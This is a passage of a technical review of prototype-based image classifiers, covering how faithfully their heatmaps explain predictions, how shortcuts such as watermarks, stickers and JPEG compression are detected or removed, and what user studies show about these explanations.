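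This is good evidence that PRP ranks pixels better than the enlargement does, but weaker evidence that a PRP map is specific to its prototype. A map that favoured edges and lettering would also do well, because the activation of any stop-sign prototype probably depends on those pixels. One could check this by adding the pixels in the order given by a different prototype's map. If the activation rose just as fast, the maps would contain little information about individual prototypes. Gautam and colleagues compared PRP only with the standard heatmap and a random order.

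### The horse photographs

The horse photographs are a practical example of what a finer map can add. An earlier study using LRP had already found a model that recognised horses in this collection by the photographer's watermark and not by any feature of the horse.

One of the ProtoPNet's horse prototypes came from a photograph of a horse galloping over grass, with the watermark in the lower left corner. The standard heatmap highlights both the grass and the text in that corner, so a viewer can't tell which matters. The PRP map concentrates on parts of the text. On a new photograph the difference is greater, because the standard heatmap spreads over the entire picture while the PRP map again highlights the watermark.

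Gautam and colleagues show the four horse prototypes with the highest activations for another test photograph. One of them responds to the watermark, according to its PRP map, but its standard heatmap covers a broad area of background. A person looking for shortcuts in that heatmap might well dismiss the prototype as harmless or think the grass was the shortcut.

These are single examples, and Gautam and colleagues do not report how the horse scores changed without the watermark, so we don't know how much the network relied on the watermark.

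### Do the maps depend on the prototype?

The main objection to PRP comes from research on the LRP rules it borrows. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* (ICML 2020) that many methods of this family produce nearly the same map regardless of which output they are supposed to explain. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

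The cause is the decision to pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually produces nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the input directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the left-hand share is 60 per cent after one layer and 50.4 per cent after three. If it all starts on the right, those shares are 40 and 49.6 per cent, so after three layers the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions such a product converges to a matrix of rank one, so the starting point can affect the overall strength of a map but not its pattern.

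They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network by replacing the relevance at the final layer with random numbers and following it backwards. Two different random starts led to relevance pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods (1 means identical directions). They also replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer. A map that stays the same after this cannot be explaining what the randomised layers do, and the maps from one group of methods hardly changed even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomised.

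PRP applies the positive-only rule to all convolutional layers after the first. Sixt and colleagues examined a composite version of LRP that does nearly the same, using a different rule only for the final dense layers. On VGG-16, the later layers could still strengthen or weaken coarse regions of the map, but could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, the maps converged across the whole image, partly because the network averages over all positions before it classifies, so each cell starts with the same relevance.

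This last part does not carry over to PRP, which starts from a single cell. A prototype affects the pattern of its map only by determining which cell the calculation starts from and by setting the shares of the 128 channels. If the convergence is strong but mostly local, the starting cell will still affect the map, but the shares will not. Two prototypes that peak in the same cell would then have nearly identical maps, even if they respond to quite different properties of the image there.

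The published maps are compatible with this. The maps for the horse photographs differ, so the relevance cannot have converged completely. But the rider, the legs and the watermark are in different parts of the picture, and different starting cells would be enough to separate them. For the stop sign with a square, all ten maps highlight the square, though they differ somewhat, mainly in how strongly they highlight it. Gautam and colleagues read this as entanglement, but maps that mainly reflected whatever stands out in that part of the sign would be expected to look the same way.

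The objection therefore mainly weakens the claim that nearly every prototype responds to the square. It is less of a problem for the claim that the network uses the watermark, which only requires the map to show the right location. It does not affect the pruning results, which are accuracies and involve no map. Gautam and colleagues cite the paper by Sixt and colleagues in their preprint, but neither version reports a randomisation test. A simple test would be to keep the starting cell, replace the prototype's values with random numbers and see whether the map changes.

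*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these methods more charitably. It accepts that their maps often barely change when the weights are randomised, but notes that they have helped to detect spurious correlations. It proposes that the maps represent the information in the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. If so, a PRP map could correctly show that the watermark reaches the network's later layers, but its colours would reveal little about how much the watermark adds to a given prototype's activation.

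### Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to get a map that satisfies all the axioms. The method treats the pixels as players who jointly produce a result and gives each pixel its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

Suppose that a prototype's activation is 2 when only the lettering of a stop sign is visible, 3 when only the yellow square is visible, 6 when both are and 0 when neither is. The lettering adds 2 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The square adds 3 or 4, so its value is 3.5. The two values sum to 6, so they satisfy completeness. Together, the lettering and the square produce one point more than the sum of their separate activations, and Shapley values divide this interaction equally between them.

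Shapley values can't be calculated exactly for a photograph, because 224 by 224 pixels can form about 10 to the power of 15,000 different groups. Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, instead applies an existing approximation called DASP to the distance between the picture and a prototype. For each group size, DASP describes the picture by a mean and a variance rather than a particular choice of pixels, and passes both through a copy of the network modified to handle them.

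The method requires small changes to the network. Wolf and colleagues drop the logarithm, so that the class score is linear in the distances, and limit the values in the grid to between 0 and 1. The network being explained is therefore not quite the standard ProtoPNet. Without the logarithm, for instance, a nearly perfect match no longer counts for several times as much as a good one. The calculation is also slow, taking about 90 minutes per image on an A100 graphics processor.

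To test the maps, they took the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and set its pixels to zero one at a time, starting with those the map marked as most relevant. If the map is good, the distance should grow quickly. The table gives the score for one backbone per dataset, where more negative is better.

| Dataset | Backbone | Standard heatmap | ProtoPFaith |
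|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | ResNeXt50 | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs (Stanford Dogs) | ResNeXt50 | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | ConvNet | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith's score is more than a thousand times larger than the standard heatmap's in every experiment, but this probably overstates its advantage. The standard heatmap is smooth, so its highest-ranked pixels lie together, and deleting them makes a small hole in the picture. ProtoPFaith's highest-ranked pixels can be scattered, and deleting them covers the picture in black specks, which may change a convolutional network's output for reasons unrelated to the prototype. Deleting pixels in random order would have helped measure the effect of the specks alone, but Wolf and colleagues compare only the two methods. Even so, the standard heatmap's scores are remarkably close to zero, which means that deleting the pixels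 it ranks highest had almost no effect on the match.

The new maps also change what a prototype seems to be. The standard heatmaps suggest small parts such as a beak or a paw, whereas ProtoPFaith indicates that most prototypes draw on a large part of the picture, often including the background. On the X-rays, almost all the standard heatmaps for pneumonia highlighted the background. The Shapley maps covered parts of the lung, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues admit that their maps are harder to interpret. Users can no longer cut a rectangle out of the image and call it the prototype.

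If prototypes really respond to most of the picture, they could easily pick up an artifact along with the object. But Wolf and colleagues planted no artifact, so their experiments do not show how well the maps would expose one.

They also found direct evidence of duplicate prototypes in networks trained on birds and dogs, which had learned identical vectors several times over. One X-ray network had only three distinct prototypes among its 14, one for one class and two for the other, and still reached a balanced accuracy of 79.8 per cent. This makes it more plausible that the stop-sign network had spare copies of a prototype for the yellow square, although that network was a different one, trained on different pictures.

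### Limiting what a cell can see

PRP and ProtoPFaith both estimate which pixels influenced a cell that could depend on any pixel in the picture. Pixel-Grounded ProtoPNet instead restricts the architecture so that each cell depends only on a limited region, called its receptive field.

The layers determine the size of that region. A single 3 by 3 convolution lets a cell draw on 3 by 3 pixels, and three in a row extend this to 7 by 7. If each of the three also halves the grid, the region is 15 by 15. By using few layers and reductions, a designer can therefore guarantee that pixels outside a given square had no influence on the cell. This does not show which pixels inside the square mattered.

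This no longer explains an existing network, since the restricted one has to be trained from scratch, and it may lose features that depend on context. It could still help with shortcuts. If the vector for the top of a stop sign cannot contain information about a sticker at the bottom, there is one fewer way for the two to become entangled, and pruning is more likely to work. This is an inference from the design, and repeating the stop-sign experiment on such a network would test it.

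### Proving what is enough for a prediction

Even with perfect maps, an explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. Users normally see only the few prototypes with the highest activations, and these may not be enough to determine the prediction. Abductive latent explanations, a method introduced in 2025, address this by searching for a set of facts about the network's internal representation that guarantees the predicted class whatever the remaining values are.

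The invented network for cows and camels is small enough to do this by hand. Each activation can lie anywhere between 0 and 9.21. For the cow on the meadow, the two highest activations are 6.81 for grass and 3.93 for the cow's head, a total of 10.74 for "cow". These two alone don't guarantee the prediction, because the activations for the camel's hump and the sand could be 9.21 each, and "camel" would then win with 18.42. Adding the hump's activation of 1.10 is enough, because "camel" can then reach at most 10.31. In this picture, any three of the four activations guarantee "cow".

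For the cow on the beach, the network predicts "camel", and only one set of three activations guarantees that prediction: the high score for sand and the low scores for grass and the cow's head. The camel's hump is not in the set, so with those three values fixed, the network would predict "camel" even if nothing in the picture resembled a camel. A list of the top prototypes would have included the sand, but it would not have shown that the sand was necessary and the hump irrelevant.

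In a real network, such a guarantee can require a very long list of activations. With ten prototypes per species and weights of 1, a rival species could in theory score 92 points. If the winning species scored 30, the explanation would have to fix at least seven activations for each of the 199 others, or almost 1,400. Better bounds can shorten the list, since a cell that is very close to one prototype can't also be close to another that is far from the first. But a list long enough to guarantee the prediction may still be too long for a person to read.

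The guarantee also applies only to the internal values. It strengthens faithfulness of score but does not show which pixels produced the value for "sand" or whether that prototype stands for sand, so someone searching for a shortcut still needs a reliable map of the pixels behind that value.

### Using the maps to find contaminated images

Gautam and colleagues use their maps to clean the training data. Each training image of the affected class has ten PRP maps, one per prototype. If some images contain an artifact, their maps should differ from the rest, so an algorithm should be able to sort the images into two groups.

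Gautam and colleagues tried several algorithms that can combine multiple maps of the same image. One of the best, Co-Reg, is a form of spectral clustering. Each image has ten maps, so Co-Reg builds ten graphs, each linking images with similar maps. It then divides the images where the links are weakest, favouring divisions that are consistent across the ten graphs. CoMVC uses a neural network to merge the ten maps before grouping the images. For comparison, the researchers also ran SpRAy, an earlier clustering method, both on its usual single LRP map per image and on the ten PRP maps joined together.

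The table shows the journal version's results, with accuracy in per cent and the F1 score in brackets. The F1 score combines the share of contaminated images found with the share of flagged images that are contaminated, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training data | SpRAy, LRP map | SpRAy, PRP maps | CoMVC | Co-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 50% of stop signs | 54.1 (0.68) | 53.5 (0.68) | 99.99 (0.99) | 99.6 (0.99) |
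| Square on 20% of stop signs | 75.9 (0.08) | 82.0 (0.28) | 82.3 (0.75) | 94.5 (0.86) |
| Square on 15%, relabelled "speed limit" | 83.2 (0.21) | 85.7 (0.30) | 66.9 (0.76) | 99.4 (0.98) |

Co-Reg scores above 94 per cent in all three cases. SpRAy's accuracies overstate its performance, because labelling every image clean would score 80 per cent when a fifth of them have the square. Its F1 scores show that it found few of the contaminated images in the second and third cases. In the first case, it put nearly everything in one group. The preprint shows that, with the maps of the best single prototype, SpRAy separated just 53 clean images from the other 1,339.

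Not all the results are stable. In the preprint, Gautam and colleagues reported that SpRAy had an accuracy of 97.6 per cent on the relabelled data and explained why it did so well there. When they repeated the runs for the journal, the average fell to 83.2 per cent, but the text still contains the old explanation. CoMVC's accuracy on the 20 per cent data varied by about 20 points between runs. Accuracy also depended on the spectral method. In the preprint, WMSC exceeded 97 per cent in all three cases, while MCGC reached only 67.5 per cent on the 50 per cent data.

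Gautam and colleagues credit the success to having several maps per image, but on the 50 per cent data SpRAy did no better with the same ten PRP maps than with one LRP map. The clustering algorithm must therefore account for much of the difference. It is also unclear how much the network contributes, because a bright yellow square of constant shape might be easy to find by clustering the photographs themselves, and neither version of the paper reports that comparison. In the relabelled case, the contaminated images are stop signs among speed-limit signs, so an algorithm could separate them without using the square.

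The objection of Sixt and colleagues matters little for this use, because the maps of images with an artifact only have to differ from those of images without one, even if all ten maps of an image look alike. At worst, the method would sometimes flag a conspicuous feature the network doesn't use, which would mean losing some training images but do no other harm.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to look at the two groups and decide which is contaminated. They also fix the number of groups at two and leave classes with several artifacts to future work. For the 20 per cent data, Co-Reg's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it misses about one contaminated image in six, so removing the flagged group would reduce the share of stop signs with a square from 20 per cent to roughly 4 per cent.

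It is unknown whether a network trained on the remaining images would ignore the square. The paper's abstract describes the cleaning as suppressing what the model might learn from artifacts, but neither the preprint nor the journal version reports a retrained network's accuracy on the clean test or the artifact test.

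## What a prototype responds to and what people see in it

Even when the map is correct, the reader still has to work out what the two patches have in common. The prototype may respond to the colour, texture or outline of a highlighted wing, or to a property of the whole photograph, such as its sharpness or the traces of a file format. A reader who picks the wrong property will misunderstand the network.

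### Patches that match for no visible reason

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network computes a high similarity between two patches exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise the reader would have to interpret the backbone's internal vectors, which nobody can do. They tested both halves of this condition on photographs of 200 bird species, using ProtoPNets with three different backbones.

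To get a match between patches that look nothing alike, researchers started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An algorithm then altered the pixels in 40 small steps, each intended to raise the prototype's similarity at some other place and lower it at the original one. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. Afterwards, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, and in one published example it did so more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still named the right species, so checking its predictions would not have revealed a problem.

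Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 photographs, trying the five most active prototypes in each. At least one of the five moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93 per cent with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered in a similar way, reduced these rates to 34 and 27 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

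Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result is not very surprising, since image classifiers in general are vulnerable to noise computed to mislead them. It still disproves the original ProtoPNet paper's inference that a patch shows the same concept as a prototype if their vectors are close, because a vector close to a head prototype need not come from a head. It doesn't establish how often the inference fails on ordinary photographs, which contain no such noise. People can also deliberately manipulate prototype explanations while keeping them convincing.

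### A shortcut without a location

The other experiment uses JPEG compression, which photographs undergo all the time. It saves space by discarding fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and at low quality it leaves faint traces all over the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their photographs to 20 per cent quality, leaving the other species' photographs as they were. The traces therefore show which half of the species a bird belongs to. Something similar can happen when people assemble a collection from several sources.

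The table shows percentage accuracy over all 200 species. In the artifact test, the photographs of the 100 affected species are compressed, and in the clean test none are. For the networks in the last two columns, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, regardless of species.

| Backbone | Compression tied to species: artifact test | Clean test | Random compression: artifact test | Clean test |
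|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

Without the compression, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the entire loss comes from the affected species. Their photographs make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on them must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points. The shortcut also made the networks look better than they were, because with the compression present they scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than ProtoPNets trained and tested on unaltered photographs.

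The explanations gave little sign of this. On a compressed photograph, the most active prototype matched a part of the bird that a person would also judge similar to it. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the uncompressed version of the same photograph, that prototype's similarity dropped sharply, and other prototypes often became the most active. They show this in examples and don't report an average drop, but the accuracies show that the networks relied on the compression.

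A heatmap can point to a shortcut that has a specific location, such as a yellow square on a stop sign or a signature. In *Tell me why*, a 2025 study of prototypes built on a large pretrained vision model, one prototype responded to text in the pictures, such as signatures, which the paper identifies as a possible unwanted bias in the dataset. A person who sees the text highlighted has a fair chance of becoming suspicious. Compression traces are harder to notice this way because they cover both the wing and the sky behind it. If a prototype responds to a wing with traces on it, even a perfectly placed heatmap highlights the wing, and the reader concludes that the network recognises wings.

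The finer maps described earlier wouldn't help, because the wing's pixels did cause the activation. Covering them would lower the score and seem to confirm the explanation. It also isn't obvious which prototype to prune, since none of them looks like compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have similar effects, though they did not test this. They also point out that an implausible explanation is easy to notice in a picture of a bird but much harder in a medical image.

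The network could still learn to do without this shortcut. Training with random compression reduced the difference between the two tests to less than 2 points and kept accuracy on the clean test within 2 points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's. The prototypes' similarities also became steadier, though not completely steady. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have applied the random compression to the original photographs, which removes the link between compression and species from the data. Someone who received a collection with half the photographs already compressed could compress the other half to match. Both remedies require knowing that compression is the problem, which the explanations did not show.

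### Measuring hue, texture and shape

Some months earlier, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to find out which property a prototype responds to. The method changes one property of a picture, runs the picture through the network again and measures how far the activation falls.

They make five altered versions of each picture. One shifts the hue, one weakens the saturation and one weakens the contrast. The fourth changes the shape by bending the picture along a sine wave, and the fifth changes the texture with a noise-removing filter that smooths the feathers but largely preserves the outline. To make the changes comparable, they adjust the settings until all five move the backbone's internal vectors by the same average distance.

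A prototype's local score for a property is the drop in activation on one picture:

local score = activation on the original − activation on the altered picture

The calculation uses the same grid cell for both pictures. For a global score, Nauta and colleagues average the local scores over all 5,994 training pictures, weighting each picture by its original activation:

global score = sum of (local score × activation) / sum of activations

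The weights matter because most pictures don't contain the prototype's pattern, so altering them barely changes the prototype's activation. Suppose three pictures have activations of 6, 4 and 0.5, and changing the hue lowers these by 2, 1 and 0. The plain average drop is 1.0, but the average weighted by the original activations is 16 / 10.5, or about 1.5, because the third picture hardly counts.

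Nauta and colleagues applied this to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet that classified birds with 78.3 per cent accuracy. Saturation and contrast usually had a small effect, while the effects of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Some of the scores contradicted what a person would guess. One prototype showed the webbed feet of a water bird, but it scored high for hue and low for shape. The test pictures of other species that activated it most showed red feet, whether webbed or not. Another prototype seemed to be a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches included birds with black eyes surrounded by light and dark stripes.

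These checks against the nearest pictures are the best evidence that the scores are informative. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent record of what each prototype responds to. They also compared the global scores from the training and test pictures and concluded that the two sets did not differ significantly. But they report p-values far below 0.001, which in an ordinary test of this kind would mean that the sets do differ, so the statistical support for the scores' stability is unclear.

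ProtoPNet's logarithm complicates comparisons between pictures. Increasing the squared distance by 0.001 lowers the score of a perfect match by 2.4 points, but lowers the score by less than 0.01 if the squared distance was already 0.1. The same change in the backbone can therefore have a large effect on the score in one picture and almost none in another. The scores are more useful for comparing hue with texture within one prototype than for comparing hue between two prototypes.

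The method also misses some things that matter for shortcuts. A reader can't tell from a high hue score whether a stop-sign prototype responds to the red of the sign or the yellow of a sticker, because the method alters the whole image and each cell draws on its surroundings. If the network can recognise something by either hue or texture, weakening only one may barely lower the activation. The alterations also overlap, and Nauta and colleagues mention that removing texture can slightly affect shape. A noise filter probably also blurs compression traces, in which case a prototype that depends on compression would get a high texture score and a reader would attribute it to a visible texture such as feathers.

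Anyone who suspects compression can add it to the list, since the method works with any alteration. Hoffmann and colleagues did essentially this when they compared compressed and uncompressed versions of a photograph. Elhadri and colleagues recommend such controlled changes because they test the model itself. A language model's description of the matching patches, by contrast, may only reflect what the language model finds in them. But changing one property at a time can only test properties someone has thought of.

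### More examples and separate colours

Other researchers have changed what the user sees or what the prototypes can encode. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches have different shapes but the same shade of blue, the user can infer that the prototype stands for the colour. Elhadri and colleagues note that the user still has to make that inference. The method would also work badly for a prototype that responds to compression, because patches of compressed wings would just look like wings to the user.

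*LucidPPN* (2024) processes colour in a separate branch of the network, so its explanations can show how much colour contributed to a match, but shape and texture remain mixed together. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates what a part is from how it looks. The model assigns each location in a picture to one of 1,024 learned parts, with at most 16 parts per picture, and stores each part's appearance as a separate attribute. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, is 83.2 per cent, against 83.4 for the backbone alone. The paper also reports a user study that supports the consistency of the parts. A picture-wide trace such as compression could in principle change the attributes of many parts in a similar way, which would reveal the trace more clearly than a highlighted wing does.

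### A zero that counts against "zero"

A prototype can also clearly look like one class but count more towards another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look Like a 0?* (2025) describes such a case in a network trained to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits. Its prototypes stand for whole images, unlike ProtoPNet's, and a decoder turns each prototype vector into a picture. The simplest version of the network was right 99.83 per cent of the time. One of its four prototypes was a clear zero, but its last-layer weights, converted into probabilities, assigned 66 per cent to "others" and 34 per cent to "zero". The twelve test images closest to this prototype were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly.

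The digit network's last layer multiplies distances by weights. An image identical to the prototype is at distance zero from it, so that prototype adds nothing to either class's score, and the image's distances to the other three prototypes decide the result. Anyone who looks at the weights can see the contradiction, but a user who sees only the pictures would misunderstand the network. The same contradiction is less likely in ProtoPNet, because it shows its weights as part of the explanation and its training discourages weights like these.

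In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a network that classified all ten digits used random prototype vectors that stayed fixed during training. It reached about the same accuracy as with learned prototypes, and its decoder still produced sharp pictures of digits. A sharp picture from this type of network is therefore no evidence that training shaped the prototype.

### What people do with the explanations

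Whether an explanation conveys its meaning also depends on its readers. The largest test with readers is still *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which consists of 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited online. Most participants were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations for photographs of birds without the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

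In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for birds, in per cent. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, GradCAM draws heatmaps for ordinary networks, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture.

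| Method | Correct predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, though ProtoPNet did slightly better than the others. When participants had to choose among four options, ProtoPNet did clearly worse than GradCAM, one of the post-hoc methods that prototype networks were supposed to improve on. Participants still liked having explanations, and said they would give them up only for a model that was, on average, 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

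A person can read an explanation correctly and still believe a wrong prediction. If the network strongly matched a sparrow's wing to a prototype of the wrong species, a faithful explanation will show a convincing match. The tasks measure whether explanations help people catch errors, which is related to but different from whether people understand what a prototype responds to.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching region. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For ProtoPNet, they found no significant correlation, which they take as a sign that people and the network judge similarity differently. But the reported ProtoPNet correlations and p-values are consistent with a calculation based on only about ten data points, which is too few to rule out moderate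 agreement.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to HIVE's design, arguing that people's fine-grained ratings of vague ideas are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the activation values and split the prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't reason that way. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because earlier trials showed that the full explanations, with ten prototypes, ten heatmaps and all the scores and weights, were too much for participants. Both points seem fair. If people can follow an explanation only when the numbers are removed, it no longer includes the part whose faithfulness the design guarantees.

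Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, used a simpler test, a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes of a class and picked the class from ten everyday categories, such as toaster, mosque and snowmobile. They were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, many of whose prototypes come from other classes. But when the same people judged the prototypes one by one, they unanimously found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's useful for recognising the class.

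A high score in this game does not rule out shortcuts, and a shortcut may even raise the score. Three of the ten snowmobile prototypes showed background, and a patch of snow is as useful a hint to a person as to the network. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained a ProtoPNet on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. All the prototypes for one of the three classes landed on the background, while accuracy remained high. They located the prototypes with the standard heatmaps, so some of the prototypes may really depend on the shapes.

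Newer studies found much the same pattern as HIVE. *EPIC* (2025), a method that explains finished networks with prototypes, gave users justified confidence in correct predictions on both everyday photographs and birds, but they had trouble recognising incorrect ones. When users saw explanations for the network's two leading classes, they could tell which one the network had predicted better than chance. In the study for *ProDG* (2026), which generates its prototypes instead of taking them from training data, participants also chose the class well above chance on everyday photographs. Both results show that the explanations carry some information about the decision, but so would a prototype that responds to a wing with compression traces on it.

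### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Artifacts are easier to find when people know what to look for, and in practice users often don't. The participants who edited a bird network in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* knew they were looking for coloured patches, and 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes clearly showed one. Someone who hadn't been told about the patches would have to notice on their own that those 27 prototypes were suspicious.

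*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested this difference directly, though not for prototype networks. The study randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one group that the model might be relying on misleading signals. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, looked at explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The explanations included heatmaps, concept scores and a ranking of training examples, which is the closest to a prototype. A control condition had no explanation. Overall, the paper concludes that such explanations may not reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect.

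People's willingness to recommend a model is an imperfect measure of whether they have noticed its shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The main study therefore showed participants pictures of unfamiliar, artificial creatures and asked them to rate individual features as relevant or irrelevant to the model. This is a better test of whether people notice shortcuts because it separates noticing the bias from deciding whether it matters.

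*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found some evidence that examples can help people foresee failures. Two groups of 25 people tried to anticipate what a program would do in a car-racing game, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. One group saw a typical situation for each of the program's actions, and the other got no explanation. The group that saw examples anticipated failures better, but its overall confidence was no higher. However, these prototypes are whole situations in a game, and people can predict that a program will fail without knowing which feature caused the failure.

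Nobody appears to have compared informed and uninformed users on a prototype network with a planted shortcut. Tests with specialists, such as doctors reading scans, are also rare, which Elhadri and colleagues attribute to their cost. A useful experiment would be to give uninformed users two ProtoPNets, one trained on images with a visible sticker tied to class and the other on images with compression tied to class, and ask them which features each network relies on. Users might well find the sticker, but they could miss the compression because that network's prototypes would show them only birds.

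## Skin lesions and hip fractures: switching prototypes off works in part

Pruning has worked better on medical images than on the stop signs, in a network trained to give each visible feature its own prototype. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) introduced the network in *PIP-Net* and tested it on birds, cars and pets. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied it to skin lesions and X-rays. They found shortcuts among its prototypes and disabled them by setting their last-layer weights to zero.

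### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes

ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, whether or not the matching parts look alike. Nauta and colleagues give the example of clip-art scenes of two children who are happy when a sun or a dog is present. A ProtoPNet could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog, because both predict the same class. A network for skin lesions could similarly merge a coloured sticker and some feature of harmless skin into one prototype, and deleting that prototype would remove both.

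PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so it needs no projection step. In the medical experiments, its backbone produces a 13 by 13 grid with 768 numbers in each cell, one per channel, and each channel is a potential prototype. A softmax within each cell turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's activation is its largest share in any cell, so it lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (clearly present). PIP-Net shows what a prototype stands for by displaying the ten training patches that activate it most.

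The first stage of training uses no labels. The algorithm makes two altered versions of each image, choosing changes that leave it looking much the same to a person, and compares the cells that show the same spot. If z′ and z″ are the shares in two such cells, the alignment loss is:

alignment loss = −average over all cells of log(z′ · z″)

Suppose there are two prototypes. If both cells have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, they agree perfectly, but their product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both cells, the loss falls to 0.20, and it reaches zero only when both cells assign everything to the same prototype. The loss therefore rewards agreement between the two versions and pushes each cell towards a single prototype.

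The network could satisfy this loss by assigning every cell of every image to one prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents this:

tanh loss = −average over all prototypes of log(tanh(sum of the prototype's activations in the batch) + ε)

A prototype that never appears in a batch of images gets a large penalty. The penalty falls to 0.27 if its activations add up to 1, and to 0.005 if they add up to 3. Each prototype has to appear somewhere, but not often, so rare features can have prototypes too.

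This first stage probably helps with shortcuts, because stickers can get their own prototypes before the network learns that they predict a class. On the X-rays, some prototypes from this stage represented markers, tags and background, and turned out to be irrelevant to the classification. A prototype from this stage shows that a feature exists in the data, but only the prototype's last-layer weights show whether the network uses it.

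The second stage adds the labels and trains the backbone and the last layer together, keeping both earlier losses. The last layer's weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. To keep explanations short, training replaces each class's weighted sum s with log(s² + 1), while the final prediction uses s itself. Raising s from 1 to 2 adds 0.92 to the training score, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.19. Large weights therefore bring little extra benefit, and reducing the weights of irrelevant prototypes helps more. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applied the public PIP-Net code to chest X-rays, the code also repeatedly shrinks small weights towards zero during training and ignores weak activations when it makes predictions.

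PIP-Net used 495 prototypes to classify the 200 bird species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and typically relied on four for each prediction. It was also more accurate, at 84.3 per cent against 79.2. Nauta and colleagues measured each prototype's "purity", the share of its ten best-matching training patches that show the same part of the bird. Purity averaged 92 per cent for PIP-Net and 44 per cent for ProtoPNet.

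High purity doesn't make a prototype relevant, however. *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (2024), which extends PIP-Net to brain scans, points out that a prototype showing only background also scores as pure. This helps when removing a shortcut, because such a prototype is easy to recognise and can be removed without losing anything useful.

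The design also allows PIP-Net to abstain. If an image contains no prototype relevant to any class, every class scores zero, whereas ProtoPNet always favours some class. Nauta and colleagues tested this with thresholds at which a network for classifying cats and dogs accepted 95 per cent of cat and dog pictures. At those thresholds, the network accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

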